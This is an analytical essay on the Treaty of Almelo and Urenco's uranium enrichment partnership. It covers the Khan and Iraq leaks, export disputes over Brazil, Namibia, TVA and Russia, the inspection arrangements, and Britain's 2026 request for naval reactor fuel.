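The Joint Committee decided in September 1979 that the existing rules were adequate in principle. It asked security experts to study some detailed improvements and agreed to monitor more closely whether each country was applying the rules. The three national security authorities would now report to it regularly, which was a bigger change than it may seem because the annex had only allowed the committee to ask for reports when it saw a need.

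The Dutch working group had also concluded that the rules would have been sufficient if people had obeyed them. The foreign minister Ben Bot (2004) repeated this in a letter to parliament and described what Urenco had changed in the Netherlands:

- The company improved its physical security and its control of who enters the site.
- It applied the "need to know" principle more strictly, so fewer specialists know about the centrifuge.
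- Every relevant job at Urenco became a position of trust, and the Dutch security service vets the people who fill them.
- New employees have a security interview when they join, and departing ones have a long interview before they leave.

A government official also supervises security under the treaty. Until 2002 that official worked for the economics ministry, which had misjudged Khan's job. The role then moved to the ministry responsible for the environment, whose inspectors also handled nuclear security and safeguards.

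The claim that the rules were good enough is convincing for the hiring of Khan, since asking the Joint Committee for consent would have given two other governments a chance to stop it. It is less convincing for what followed, because the treaty gave the Netherlands' partners no independent way to discover the suspicions it kept quiet about. Regular reports help, but each country still writes its own.

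### The leak to Iraq

About a decade after Khan left, centrifuge documents reached Iraq through Germans who had worked for MAN Technologie, an engineering firm that developed centrifuges for the German side of Urenco. The best known, Bruno Stemmler and Karl-Heinz Schaab, both advised Iraqi engineers in the late 1980s, and Schaab sold them classified design documents. Iraq had tested prototypes but had no working plant when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme.

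International inspectors learned the extent of this help gradually, much of it only after Iraq handed over a large collection of papers in 1995. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge work, kept a set of documents and parts buried in his garden until 2003. A German court convicted Schaab of treason in 1999.

The two cases required different precautions. Khan should not have had the access he got. Stemmler and Schaab needed access for their work, and stricter vetting when they were hired would probably have found nothing, because the danger arose later, when they had expertise and papers to sell.

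| Safeguard | Khan | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee's consent for citizens of other countries | Nobody asked for it | Did not apply, as the men were German |
| Vetting | Too light, because the ministry graded the job too low | No known failure at hiring |
| Access only for those who need it | Failed when Khan translated papers at Almelo, and probably at FDO too | The men had needed access for their jobs |
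| Control of documents | Veerman reported centrifuge drawings at Khan's home | Failed, as Schaab had classified papers to sell |
| Prompt report to the partners | Failed for at least 31 months | Inspectors uncovered much of the leak years later |

Annex II does not deal with people who have left the project. Governments can keep former staff under a legal duty of secrecy and threaten them with prison, as Germany did, but they cannot make them forget what they know. The exit interviews Bot described are a sensible reminder of that duty but do little else. Stricter control of documents offers more protection, because an engineer who only remembers how a machine works is less useful to a buyer than one who brings the drawings.

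### Would separate national programmes have leaked less?

In each leak, the known initial failures all happened inside one country. A Dutch ministry graded Khan's job and a Dutch company employed him. The men who helped Iraq had worked for a German firm. If the three countries had never joined forces, they would probably still have used the same contractors and security services.

FDO's record before the treaty supports this view. In 1987 it emerged, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, that two Czech trainees had been at the laboratory from 1968 and might have had access to all its secret centrifuge research. Czechoslovakia was then a Soviet ally. Nobody appears to have shown that the trainees took anything, but FDO was letting foreigners close to the work while the Dutch programme was still purely national and held no British or German secrets.

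The partnership made a leak more damaging. By most accounts, Pakistan began with a Dutch centrifuge design and later moved to a better German one. Khan could have taken the Dutch design from a purely Dutch programme. He would have had much more trouble getting the German one without the joint project, which brought West German papers to Almelo and created a need for a translator.

Other joint projects have had the same weakness, because a country that relies on a partner's vetting is exposed to the partner's mistakes. Klaus Fuchs, one of the atomic spies Dalyell compared Khan to, came to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos with a British team, and the Americans had relied on Britain to clear him.

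In return, the partnership had a safeguard that no national programme had, because two other governments could refuse a foreigner access. This safeguard worked only if the host country consulted them, and the Netherlands did not. Separate programmes would therefore probably have leaked about as often, but each leak would have given away less. The three governments could have limited some of the damage without separating by keeping each country's most advanced designs away from sites and contractors that did not need them. The stricter "need to know" rule after 1979 was a late step in that direction.

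## Export decisions and what the partners fought over

Khan took centrifuge knowledge out of the Netherlands without permission. A lawful export from the partnership needs the consent of all three governments, which vote in the Joint Committee under Article II(5)(d) of the treaty. The best-documented dispute over export consent came in the 1970s, when West Germany wanted to help Brazil build a nuclear industry.

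### What an export has to pass

Article II(5)(d) covers information, licences to use information or inventions, and "equipment or materials developed, produced or processed" in the joint work. Article VII, in the UK government printing, also requires international safeguards on exports. These safeguards are meant to verify that no country without nuclear weapons uses the partnership's material to acquire them.

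Exports need national permits as well as the committee's approval. The Dutch trade minister decides on export licences for shipments from the Netherlands to countries outside the European Union. A licence requires assurances from the receiving government, and the uranium must stay under IAEA supervision for as long as that government has jurisdiction over it. According to the 2019 letter to the Tweede Kamer, these conditions follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The safety authority, ANVS, must also permit the transport, but it cannot legally refuse one that is safe and secure. A Dutch government with a political objection therefore has to act through its committee vote or the export licence.

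The customer accepts further terms in the contract. Tony Benn told the Commons in 1978 that all Urenco contracts contained safeguards clauses, as Hansard records.

Most of what Urenco exports is uranium it has enriched for a fee. An electricity company typically supplies the uranium and pays for the separative work. A reactor uses up this fuel within a few years, so a customer that breaks its promises can lose the next delivery. But a country that obtains centrifuges, or the knowledge to make them, can enrich uranium for itself, and the supplier cannot take that knowledge back. The treaty requires a unanimous vote for either kind of export. When Brazil asked for both, the partners answered the two requests differently.

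### Centrifuges for Brazil

West Germany and Brazil signed their nuclear agreement on 27 June 1975, and it was still in force fifty years later, according to DW's *Controversial German-Brazilian nuclear agreement turns 50* (2025). It provided for eight power reactors, an enrichment plant, a plant to reprocess spent fuel and a uranium mining project (CIA, *Brazil and the Nuclear Question*). The West German government expected it to create more than 100,000 jobs over 15 years and to give German industry access to Brazilian uranium. Bandarra's *From Bonn with love* (2021) reconstructs the negotiations from German and Brazilian archives.

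Brazil's first choice for the enrichment plant was Urenco's centrifuge. When West Germany asked its partners for permission, Britain lodged a diplomatic protest, and both Britain and the Netherlands vetoed the transfer. West Germany had doubts too. Peter Hermes, who led its negotiating team, thought it would be dangerous for European firms to sell machines that could make weapons-grade uranium.

The veto blocked the export of centrifuges, but West Germany had another enrichment method to offer. A research centre in Karlsruhe had developed the jet-nozzle process, in which uranium hexafluoride mixed with a light gas flows fast around a tight curve and the heavier isotope drifts outwards. The Treaty of Almelo covers only centrifuges, so Britain and the Netherlands had no vote on exports of the jet nozzle.

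West German officials argued that the jet nozzle process consumed too much energy to be useful for bombs. This was a poor argument, since South Africa had licensed the same technology in 1974 and later used it in making nuclear explosives. The two vetoes did protect the better technology, but Brazil avoided the dangers of the jet nozzle mainly because it worked badly and never proved commercially viable there.

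### Fuel for Brazil

The agreement also relied on Urenco to enrich fuel for the first two German-built reactors, Angra II and III, from 1981. Brazil's nuclear company, Nuclebras, had contracted for 2,000 tonnes. That figure probably refers to separative work, in which case it was about five times Urenco's whole output in 1979. As of February 1980, Urenco had not yet supplied any country outside its three home countries, according to an answer in Hansard (1980).

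The Dutch worried about the plutonium that forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, not the fuel itself, which would not be enriched enough for a bomb. Brazil planned to separate this plutonium by reprocessing the spent fuel, and it had not joined the NPT. India had obtained the plutonium for its 1974 explosion from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

At first the Dutch government refused to authorise any uranium for Brazil unless Brazil joined the NPT. Britain was easier to satisfy, particularly after Brazil accepted IAEA safeguards in an agreement with West Germany and the agency on 26 February 1976. The Dutch argued that even with full safeguards Brazil could make a "crude explosive device", and they wanted the plutonium kept in an international store. The IAEA's Statute allowed for one, but none existed. Brazil rejected any arrangement that would treat it worse than other countries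 without nuclear weapons.

In December 1977 the Dutch government accepted weaker terms. Brazil could store the plutonium under IAEA rules if such rules existed by 1985, when the first Urenco fuel would be due for reprocessing. If they did not, Brazil and the three partners would work out special arrangements. Brazil agreed in January, according to Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies*.

The Dutch parliament rejected the compromise a few weeks later. It wanted the storage terms agreed by 1981, before any fuel left for Brazil. It also wanted every new Urenco customer to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all the customer's nuclear activities, not just what Urenco supplied. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978), a secret briefing for senior American officials, reported both demands on 7 February.

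### How much the Dutch veto was worth

The CIA judged Dutch leverage "slight", even though Urenco could not send uranium to Brazil from any of its plants without a Dutch vote. It expected Britain and West Germany to supply Brazil on their own if the Netherlands kept resisting. According to a later issue of the CIA briefing, the agency thought in March that West German officials were probably promising this to Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel.

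Such a delivery would have broken the treaty, so the threat amounted to a threat to end the partnership. It became more believable as July 1981 approached, because any partner could then give notice to leave. Bannink notes that threats to terminate the treaty became a way to force decisions.

Brazil's President Geisel discussed the Dutch demands with his ministers on 13 February 1978, and his foreign minister recorded the meeting ten days later in *Memorandum, Foreign Minister Azeredo da Silveira, Information for the President of Brazil* (Azeredo da Silveira, 1978). He wrote that the Germans were increasingly irritated with the Dutch and that Bonn seemed willing not to renew the Urenco agreement. The ministers expected West Germany's commitments to Urenco to lapse in 1981, so they planned to complain to the Germans about Brazil's uncertain fuel supply and then ask them to sell it a centrifuge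 plant. The foreign minister suggested that Brazil might even sign the NPT in exchange.

They had misread the treaty. Its secrecy rules continue to bind a government that leaves, so West Germany would not have been free to sell the joint technology. Geisel himself doubted that the Nuclear Suppliers Group would allow the sale. Still, the plan shows that the Dutch position was dangerous. By holding out for stricter terms on fuel, the Netherlands might have broken up the arrangement that kept centrifuges out of Brazil.

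Financial concerns also weakened the Dutch bargaining position. The government wanted to expand the Almelo plant, and the CIA thought that Britain and West Germany could have claimed "enormous damages" if parliament had refused. Some West German businessmen were disappointed when parliament approved the expansion, because they had hoped a refusal would give them an excuse to push the Dutch out of Urenco and build a plant at Gronau.

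Bannink writes that parliament agreed to enlarge Almelo on the assumption that this would prevent a West German plant. But the three governments had already secretly agreed in the Joint Committee, in 1974 and 1977, that such a plant would become possible once Urenco's total capacity reached 2,000 tonnes. If he is right, parliament was trying to prevent something its own government had already agreed to allow.

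Many in the Netherlands wanted to go further than their government. At a congress of the Labour party, which was then leading the government, members voted by 6,511 to 5,114 against expanding Almelo, but the party's ministers ignored them. Kernenergie in Nederland also reports that the argument over Brazil ended when a later centre-right coalition won the vote on the deliveries with 81 of the chamber's 150 seats. Several Christian Democrats who had criticised the sale for months voted for it under the threat of a cabinet crisis.

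### The settlement of September 1978

The four governments were still in talks in May, according to Hansard (1978). The Netherlands and Brazil exchanged notes in Brasilia on 1 September. The notes, printed in Tractatenblad's *Levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978), applied the 1976 safeguards agreement to all uranium enriched in the Netherlands and to any nuclear material that Brazil later produced from it. Brazil could re-export this material only with West German consent.

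Three days later the Dutch closed a gap in that arrangement. In notes that Tractatenblad published under the same title, West Germany promised to obtain Dutch agreement before consenting to any re-export of material that came from the Netherlands. It also promised to tell the Dutch how Brazil would physically protect the material, and to seek their agreement to any change. Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal database, still listed the notes as in force in December 2025.

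| What the Dutch government or parliament wanted | What the notes provided |
|---|---|
| Brazil joins the NPT | Nothing |
| Storage terms agreed before the first delivery | Storage terms due before Brazil reprocessed Urenco fuel |
| International control of the plutonium | An IAEA scheme or, failing that, one that all four governments agreed |
| A say over re-exports | Dutch consent, given through West Germany |
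| Full-scope safeguards for new customers | Nothing |

The dispute centred on the terms for storing plutonium, which were open to interpretation. If no IAEA scheme existed, the plutonium had to be stored under arrangements that all four governments accepted. The notes did not explicitly require Brazil to postpone reprocessing if the governments failed to agree. The Dutch ambassador tried to settle this in a separate statement. He said that work on a special scheme would start if no IAEA scheme was in place at least two years before reprocessing, and that one or the other would be ready in time. He presented this as a common interpretation, but Brazil's published reply did not mention it.

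The Dutch had obtained a deadline and a second veto over re-exports, and Britain and West Germany had obtained the sale. The terms were closer to the British and West German position, since fuel could leave before anybody had designed the store. It is hard to judge how well they would have worked, because the programme shrank. According to Bandarra, Brazil finished only one of the planned reactors. But the Dutch were right to doubt Brazilian assurances, because Brazil was also running a parallel nuclear programme, linked to its military, that became officially known only in the late 1980s.

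### Uranium from Namibia

The partners' next dispute was with the United Nations, over uranium coming into their plants. South Africa occupied Namibia in defiance of the UN and exported uranium from a large mine there. In 1974 the UN Council for Namibia, which the General Assembly had set up to administer the territory, decreed that nobody could take Namibia's natural resources without the Council's consent.

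In the 1980s, the UN General Assembly asked the Netherlands, West Germany and Britain to change the Urenco treaty so that the company would stop processing Namibian uranium. No country voted against the resolution and 23 abstained, including all three partners, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *VN-resolutie eist stoppen met verrijken Namibisch uranium*. The Dutch government abstained even though it said it opposed the use of this uranium.

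The request to change the treaty was logical because Article II(5)(d) gives each government a veto over what leaves the three countries but none over what enters them. The Netherlands could not have stopped the imports by voting no in the Joint Committee. It would have needed either its partners' agreement to amend the treaty or a national ban, which would have applied only to Almelo and sent the work to Capenhurst or Gronau.

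In 1987 the Council for Namibia sued Urenco's Dutch company, its Dutch shareholder and the Dutch state in The Hague. A court could bind these defendants without British or West German consent, so a lawsuit could get around the unanimity rule. But it would have been hard to prove which uranium came from Namibia, because customers owned the material and processors mixed uranium from different mines before it reached the enrichment plant. The case appears to have ended without a ruling on the main question after Namibia became independent in 1990.

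### Fuel for reactors that make tritium

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an electricity company owned by the US government, produces tritium for American nuclear warheads in a civil power station. Half of the tritium in a warhead decays in about 12 years, so it needs regular topping up. In 2017 TVA planned to spread production over four reactors at two sites, Watts Bar and Sequoyah. That spring, its board approved a $500 million contract with Urenco's American subsidiary to supply enriched uranium for those four reactors until 2030.

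No partner government is known to have objected. According to a 2014 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which Bannink quotes, Urenco's lawyers argued that TVA would use the uranium mainly to generate electricity and that any tritium would be a by-product, and the Joint Committee accepted this view in 2005.

The US government, as the buyer, drew a stricter line between civil and military use than its suppliers reportedly did. It counted tritium production as military and wanted to use only "unobligated" uranium for it, meaning uranium free of any promise of peaceful use. Urenco's uranium did not meet that standard, even when the company enriched it in New Mexico.

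In 2017, Left party members asked when the German government had decided to allow the sales. The government told the Bundestag that it had made no such decision. It said that, as far as it knew, TVA bought fuel containing uranium enriched by Urenco but did not use that fuel to make tritium, and it did not defend the by-product argument.

The denial may well be correct. Bannink reports that the United States found another stock of enriched uranium, which postponed its need for Urenco's, and TVA could have kept the two supplies separate. But if so, American policy prevented the military use without any help from the Joint Committee.

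The treaty's wording may explain why the committee did not vote on American sales one by one. Uranium that Urenco enriches in New Mexico for an American customer is not exported from the three countries. A government that disliked the TVA contract might have needed its partners' support to stop it.

The Laka Foundation, a Dutch research and campaign group, tried to obtain the committee's papers. An Amsterdam court refused, finding that the treaty's secrecy rules took precedence over national law on public access. As a result, nobody outside the governments can check whether a representative raised doubts in 2005.

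### Depleted uranium for Russia

Enrichment produces far more depleted uranium than enriched uranium. In 1995 Urenco contracted the Russian company Tenex to enrich this depleted uranium back to the level of natural uranium and return the result. Most of what Urenco sent stayed in Russia, because re-enrichment yields little usable uranium. Bannink estimates that Urenco had shipped about 100,000 tonnes by 2009, more than half of it from Almelo. Tenex then let the contract lapse, saying it was no longer profitable.

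Opponents called this the dumping of nuclear waste. In 2008 the highest Dutch administrative court classed the material as a raw material, because Urenco intended to have it reused. The stricter rules on waste therefore did not apply.

The Dutch government also made a licensing mistake. It gave Urenco three export licences for Russia in 2015, and in January 2016 the environment minister, Melanie Schultz, told parliament that it had been wrong to issue one of them, for 1,000 tonnes of depleted uranium (DutchNews, *Russian export licence for uranium was wrong*, 2016).

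Large shipments from Germany resumed in 2019 under a new contract, and 6,000 tonnes left Gronau that year through the port of Amsterdam. Protests spread from Germany to the Netherlands and Russia, where 70,000 people signed a petition. In the Dutch parliament, Kröger and Van Eijs (2019) questioned in *Motie van de leden Kröger en Van Eijs* whether Russia processed the material properly. They noted that the Netherlands indirectly owned a third of the company sending it and had a storage site only 250 kilometres from Gronau.

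A week before the motion was tabled, the Dutch government had told parliament that Urenco's Dutch plant had sent no depleted uranium to Russian enrichment plants since 2009 and had no plans to do so. That statement covered only enrichment plants, and Bannink found that in 2019 ANVS had given the plant a permit to transport depleted uranium to a Russian fuel factory. By the end of January 2020 the plant still lacked the export licence it needed.

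Bannink also argues that the Netherlands could have vetoed the German shipments. The treaty's wording supports him, because depleted uranium is material "processed" in the joint work and it was leaving the three countries. The Dutch government could not have used its power over transport through Amsterdam to stop the shipments, since ANVS must permit any that are safe. It did have a vote in the committee, but apparently did not want to use it. Germany reasonably had no non-proliferation objection, since depleted uranium is a poor starting point for a bomb and Russia already had nuclear weapons and far larger stocks of its own. The protesters were mainly concerned about waste, safety and Russia's treatment of the material, issues the committee was not set up to judge.

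The exports ended when Urenco broke off its dealings with Russia in February 2022, and Bundestag records show that its German company has sent no depleted uranium there since. Some imports from Russia continued. Almost two years after the invasion, ANVS permitted up to six shipments of enriched uranium from Russia to Almelo, according to Laka Foundation's *Despite “commitments”, Urenco Almelo continues to enrich Russian uranium*. A French power company had ordered the work, and a Urenco spokesperson said that refusing it would breach the contract. As with Namibia, the treaty gave no government a veto because the uranium was being imported.

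### Whose standard prevailed

Unanimity favoured whichever government was content with what would happen if the committee made no decision. That government was not consistently the strictest partner or the most permissive one.

| Dispute | What would happen without a decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges for Brazil | No transfer | The strictest partners' standard |
| Fuel for Brazil | No lawful delivery, but two partners were reportedly ready to deliver anyway | A bargain |
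| Namibian uranium | Imports would continue | The most permissive standard |
| Fuel for TVA | Sales would continue | The most permissive standard |
| Depleted uranium for Russia | No lawful export, on the treaty's wording | Exports continued, as no government is known to have objected |

The dispute over fuel for Brazil is the best evidence of how the veto worked under pressure, because a government fought hard over it and much of the record is public. The Netherlands could delay the sale and improve its terms, but it could not impose its own standard on partners who were prepared to leave. Money was one reason to compromise, but Dutch ministers also argued that they had to satisfy Britain and West Germany to keep some influence over their future exports.

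The American and Russian cases are weaker evidence of the veto's strength, because nobody tried to use it. The committee's refusals are confidential, so the strictest partner may have won more often than the public cases suggest.

Timing also mattered. Britain and the Netherlands stopped the centrifuge transfer before West Germany had promised it to Brazil. By the time the Dutch parliament demanded stricter terms for the fuel, Urenco had already signed a contract, and its partners were complaining that the delay was hurting its reputation as a supplier.

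## The limits on military use and Britain's 2026 request

The Treaty of Almelo relies on two articles to keep a partner from enriching uranium for military purposes at home, which a government's veto over exports does not prevent. Article VI limits what the partners may do with the joint technology, and Article VII provides for inspection. The three governments wrote both articles with nuclear weapons in mind. In June 2026 Britain asked Urenco for help with another military use, fuel for its submarines' reactors.

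### Two promises about weapons

Under Article VI(1), the governments promise "jointly and separately" to ensure that no information, equipment or nuclear material from the partnership helps a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons. In the text HMSO printed, the definition of such a state expressly includes members of the treaty. It leaves out Britain, which had tested a bomb in 1952, but covers West Germany and the Netherlands, which therefore gave up any use of the joint technology for bombs of their own.

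This promise is strict because the governments undertook to ensure a result, not just to try. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, after building an enrichment programme partly with what Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Under the wording, the Netherlands had broken the promise. Arguably Britain and West Germany had too, since they made it jointly, although the Dutch had told them nothing about Khan for years. No partner is known to have brought a claim.

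Article VI(2) requires the governments to ensure that Urenco and any other joint enterprise do not produce "weapons grade uranium for the manufacture of nuclear weapons" or other nuclear explosives. The treaty does not define weapons grade, but the purpose of production matters more. If Urenco enriched uranium to 93 per cent for a submarine reactor, the material could be used in a bomb, but Urenco would not have made it for that purpose. The International Panel on Fissile Materials also concludes that Article VI(2) does not forbid naval fuel. The article also does not cover low-enriched fuel for a reactor that makes tritium for warheads.

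The preamble supports this reading. It begins with the importance of enriched uranium "for purposes other than the manufacture of nuclear weapons", a wider category than peaceful purposes. The drafters took their 1967 cut-off from the NPT, which repeatedly refers to peaceful uses, but they left the word "peaceful" out of their own articles.

The partners have equal shares and equal votes, but Article VI does not treat them equally on weapons.

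| | Britain | Germany and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Joint technology for the country's own nuclear weapons | No ban in Article VI | Ban under VI(1) |
| Weapons-grade uranium from Urenco for bombs | Ban under VI(2) | Ban under VI(1) and VI(2) |
| Weapons-grade uranium from Urenco for submarines | No ban in Article VI | No ban in Article VI |
| IAEA inspection | By a voluntary agreement | Compulsory under the NPT |

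The three states are formally equal on submarine fuel, but only Britain has nuclear submarines. Their inequality on weapons would have existed without the Treaty of Almelo, because the NPT had already divided them in the same way. Germany is also bound by the 1990 treaty on its reunification, in which it again renounced nuclear weapons.

### Who inspects

Article VII requires "appropriate safeguards procedures" to verify that the governments keep their promises in Article VI. When the three countries signed the treaty, West Germany and the Netherlands belonged to Euratom and Britain did not. The article therefore relied on Euratom's inspectors for West Germany and the Netherlands and on the British government's own accounting measures for Britain, along with any IAEA inspections each country had accepted.

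The partners also agreed to consult and exchange visits to make sure these procedures were satisfactory and effective, which gave each government some opportunity to check on the others. They made no comparable agreement for protecting secrets.

Britain joined Euratom in 1973 and left in 2020 as part of Brexit, so it is again responsible for its own accounting. The German government told the Bundestag in March 2026 that the IAEA verifies the use of nuclear material at all four Urenco sites, as do Euratom at Almelo and Gronau, ONR at Capenhurst, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at Eunice in the United States.

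The change at Capenhurst is a loss for Germany and the Netherlands. Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, whereas ONR is a British public body. Capenhurst is the only Urenco plant in a treaty state with nuclear weapons, and it now has one independent international inspectorate instead of two.

### Inspecting a hall full of secrets

Much of the inspection of an enrichment plant is bookkeeping. Inspectors weigh the cylinders of uranium hexafluoride that go in and out, take samples, and compare the results with the operator's records. These checks can reveal missing uranium, but they may be too slow to catch an operator who rearranges part of a cascade to make bomb material. To detect that quickly, inspectors have to enter the centrifuge hall. Operators did not want them there, because IAEA inspectors come from many countries and might learn something about the centrifuges'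 design.

The countries with centrifuge technology worked on this problem between 1980 and 1983, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The six parties were Australia, Japan, the United States, the three Almelo governments acting as one, and the two inspectorates, Euratom and the IAEA. They settled on short visits without warning:

1. Inspectors arrive at the plant and ask to enter a cascade hall.
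2. The operator must let them in within two hours. That is enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not to undo a rearranged cascade.
3. The inspectors follow an agreed route and check whether anybody has changed the pipes between the machines. They can also take measurements through the pipe walls to find out whether the gas inside is highly enriched.
4. They do not open the centrifuges, study the drawings or visit the workshops that make the parts.

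For a plant with a capacity of up to 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the parties planned four to twelve such visits annually. How much protection this gives depends on how long the cheating takes. Suppose an operator secretly converts 50 tonnes of annual capacity, about one-ninetieth of what Gronau may operate. Making 25 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium would take about 35 days from natural uranium, or 11 days from reactor fuel at 4.5 per cent. If n visits fall at random during the year, the chance that at least one of them falls within a period of w days is

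1 − (1 − w/365)ⁿ

| Visits a year | 35 days, from natural uranium | 11 days, from reactor fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 12 | 70 per cent | 31 per cent |

Unannounced visits alone would therefore miss most quick attempts. Detection became more likely in the 1990s, when the IAEA began wiping dust from surfaces in enrichment plants and sending it to laboratories that can identify microscopic particles of highly enriched uranium. These particles may remain long after an operator has put the pipes back. The operator would also have to keep the missing feed from showing up in the plant's accounts.

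The method's designers concentrated on highly enriched uranium, so it is less effective at detecting a plant that secretly makes extra reactor fuel for someone to enrich further elsewhere.

### Inspection in a weapon state

The same visits serve a different purpose at Capenhurst. If inspectors found bomb material at Gronau or Almelo, that would reveal a breach of the NPT and perhaps a new nuclear power. Britain already has nuclear weapons, and the NPT does not oblige it to accept inspection. Under its Voluntary Offer Agreement with the IAEA, Britain lists civil plants and the agency chooses which to inspect.

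One reason to inspect a plant in a weapon state is fair competition. Companies in Japan, West Germany and the Netherlands did not want to bear the cost and commercial risk of inspection while their British and American rivals avoided it, so the Hexapartite parties expected Britain and the United States to open their centrifuge plants too. Another reason is that Britain's partners need evidence that Urenco is keeping to Article VI(2).

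According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the Almelo treaty would in practice prevent Britain from taking the Capenhurst plant, or any of its cascades, off the list of plants open to IAEA inspection. But if the plant made military material, Britain could legally withdraw that material from inspection.

This would make Article VI(2) hard to verify. Weapons-grade uranium for a submarine differs from weapons-grade uranium for a warhead only in its purpose, which inspectors cannot confirm once they can no longer track the material. The other partners could reasonably argue that "appropriate" procedures must include tracking the uranium further. But the Joint Committee must decide questions about safeguards unanimously, so Britain could block any stricter procedure.

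### Why Britain wants its own fuel

British submarine reactors use weapons-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that Britain made its own military supply at the Capenhurst diffusion plant until 1962 and has relied on the United States since then. The two countries' 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, last amended in 2024, allows transfers for naval fuel, weapons and other military purposes.

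The American supply is no longer as secure as it was. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium in 1992 and has since fuelled its navy from surplus stock. It has no plant that can make more, though it has awarded the company BWXT a contract to build a pilot plant. The panel thinks Britain's plan is connected with this uncertainty.

Britain announced the plan in a short written statement on 6 November 2024. The government said in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024) that it was exploring how to "re-establish a nuclear fuel cycle for reactor fuel for defence purposes". It promised to respect the NPT and the voluntary moratorium of 1995, under which Britain makes no material for nuclear explosives. It also promised to keep civil and defence material separate and to comply with its agreement with the IAEA. The statement did not mention Urenco.

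On 29 June 2026, Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it for support. The company later told Wyputta (2026), in *Deutscher Urananreicherer*, that the request concerned the "possible" rebuilding of the fuel cycle at Capenhurst, so the plan was apparently not yet final.

The campaign website umweltFAIRaendern has confused this request with another project at Capenhurst. Its *Militärische Interessen* (2026) connects the British submarines with enrichment to almost 20 per cent, which is the level of the HALEU that Urenco plans to make there for advanced civil reactors. The UK Government's *Civil nuclear fuel use* (2026) confirms that civil reactors in Britain will use uranium enriched to at most 20 per cent, far below what the navy's present reactors need.

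In a five-day trial that ended on 1 May 2026, Urenco produced samples at Capenhurst enriched to 7 per cent, above the usual levels for reactor fuel. Enriching natural uranium to 7 per cent takes about 77 per cent of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade, at 90 per cent, on the same assumptions about tails as before. But the trial was for a civil product and does not show that Urenco has started on the navy's request.

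### The Dutch letter and the German silence

The Dutch foreign minister, Berendsen, informed parliament of the request on the day Urenco announced it, writing also on behalf of the ministers for trade and finance and the state secretary for climate. He said that Britain had reserved the option of using Urenco's technology for national defence when the joint enterprise was founded, and that Urenco was therefore bound to help. The cabinet thought that Britain's ambition contributed to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies, and declined to comment further on the British programme.

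The International Panel on Fissile Materials took this as apparent approval, and noted that the government had given no sign that it would ask parliament for consent. The letter is a change from the 1970s, when Dutch ministers fought their partners for years over the plutonium in Brazil's spent fuel. One difference is that Britain is an ally with its own nuclear weapons, whereas Brazil had stayed outside the NPT. Dutch voters may also see British submarines differently since Russia invaded Ukraine.

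Germany had made no public statement when the panel wrote its analysis. The panel suggested that the government might still be working out its position or might prefer to avoid a public discussion. It also pointed out that the German government was under less pressure to explain itself because the German state, unlike the Dutch state, owned no shares in Urenco.

In July the Left party put questions to the government, according to umweltFAIRaendern. Campaign groups called for a German veto. In August Wyputta wrote that Urenco was losing its exclusively civil character and becoming part of the nuclear arms industry.

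Article VI gives little support to that description, because fuel for a submarine's engine is not a weapon. But the distinction is weak in Britain's case, because its entire nuclear arsenal is carried on submarines that could not patrol without reactor fuel. Campaigners have good reason to say that Urenco would be supporting the British deterrent, even without breaking the treaty.

In late August, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung* (2026), the German government firmly rejected a report that it was discussing German funding for British and French nuclear weapons programmes. The denial did not cover Urenco. Some November reports linked Germany's plan to buy a stake in Urenco with military aims. Stenlund, citing *Handelsblatt*, describes the company as central to Britain's deterrent, and taz inferred a military motive for the purchase. If these unconfirmed reports are right, Berlin is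 unlikely to want to stop the British plan, but they are not a formal answer to Britain's request.

### Looking for the British reservation

The Dutch letter makes two legal claims: that Britain reserved the right to use the technology for defence, and that Urenco must cooperate.

Neither the articles of the treaty nor Annex I, on patents, contains an express British reservation. The International Panel on Fissile Materials also found it unclear whether anybody had documented one at the time. The letter places the reservation at the founding of the enterprise, not in the treaty, so a record of it would most likely be in the company's founding documents, a shareholders' agreement or letters between the governments.

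Article III's ban on competing with Urenco and its rule on offering new research to the company apply only to *commercial* work, and Annex I repeats that limit for patents. This wording suggests that the drafters left room for defence work, and Britain's lawyers might have chosen it to keep military enrichment outside the partnership. But governments thinking only about business could have chosen the same wording.

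Annex I left Britain free to use its own pre-treaty designs, but those are now more than fifty years old. It promises licences for later inventions only for work inside the partnership or for uses other than centrifuge enrichment. A British military enrichment plant outside the partnership would fit neither category, so Annex I does not entitle it to a modern centrifuge.

The published text gives more support to the claim that Urenco must cooperate than to the reservation itself. Article III(1)(b) gives Urenco a duty to meet enrichment orders from the three countries, which becomes binding if the customer's government covers any shortfall in funding. This duty does not exclude military customers, so the British navy could place such an order, as long as the uranium was not for bombs.

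### Two possible plants

An order for enrichment would suit a Urenco-owned plant, but the panel considers a British military plant outside Urenco, equipped with ETC's centrifuges, more practical. The treaty affects the two options differently.

| Provision | Plant owned by Urenco | Separate British plant |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to meet orders, III(1)(b) | Helps Britain if it pays | Does not apply |
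| Ban on commercial rivals, III(1)(a) | No obstacle | No obstacle if the plant is not commercial |
| Approval of major sites, II(5)(f) | Partners can veto a major new installation | No vote |
| Exports, II(5)(d) | No vote while everything stays in the three countries | No vote on centrifuges from Germany or the Netherlands |
| Use of shared information, IV(2) | Less of a problem | Britain may need its partners' agreement |
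| Ban on uranium for bombs, VI(2) | Applies | Does not apply |
| Safeguards, VII | Apply | Probably do not apply |

If the plant were inside Urenco, Britain would benefit from the company's duty to fill orders, but it would have to accept inspection and its partners' vote on a major new installation. A separate plant would avoid the inspection and the vote, but Britain could not use Article III(1)(b) to demand help building it, because it would be asking for centrifuges and advice rather than enrichment services. The Dutch statement that Urenco must cooperate would then depend on the unpublished reservation.

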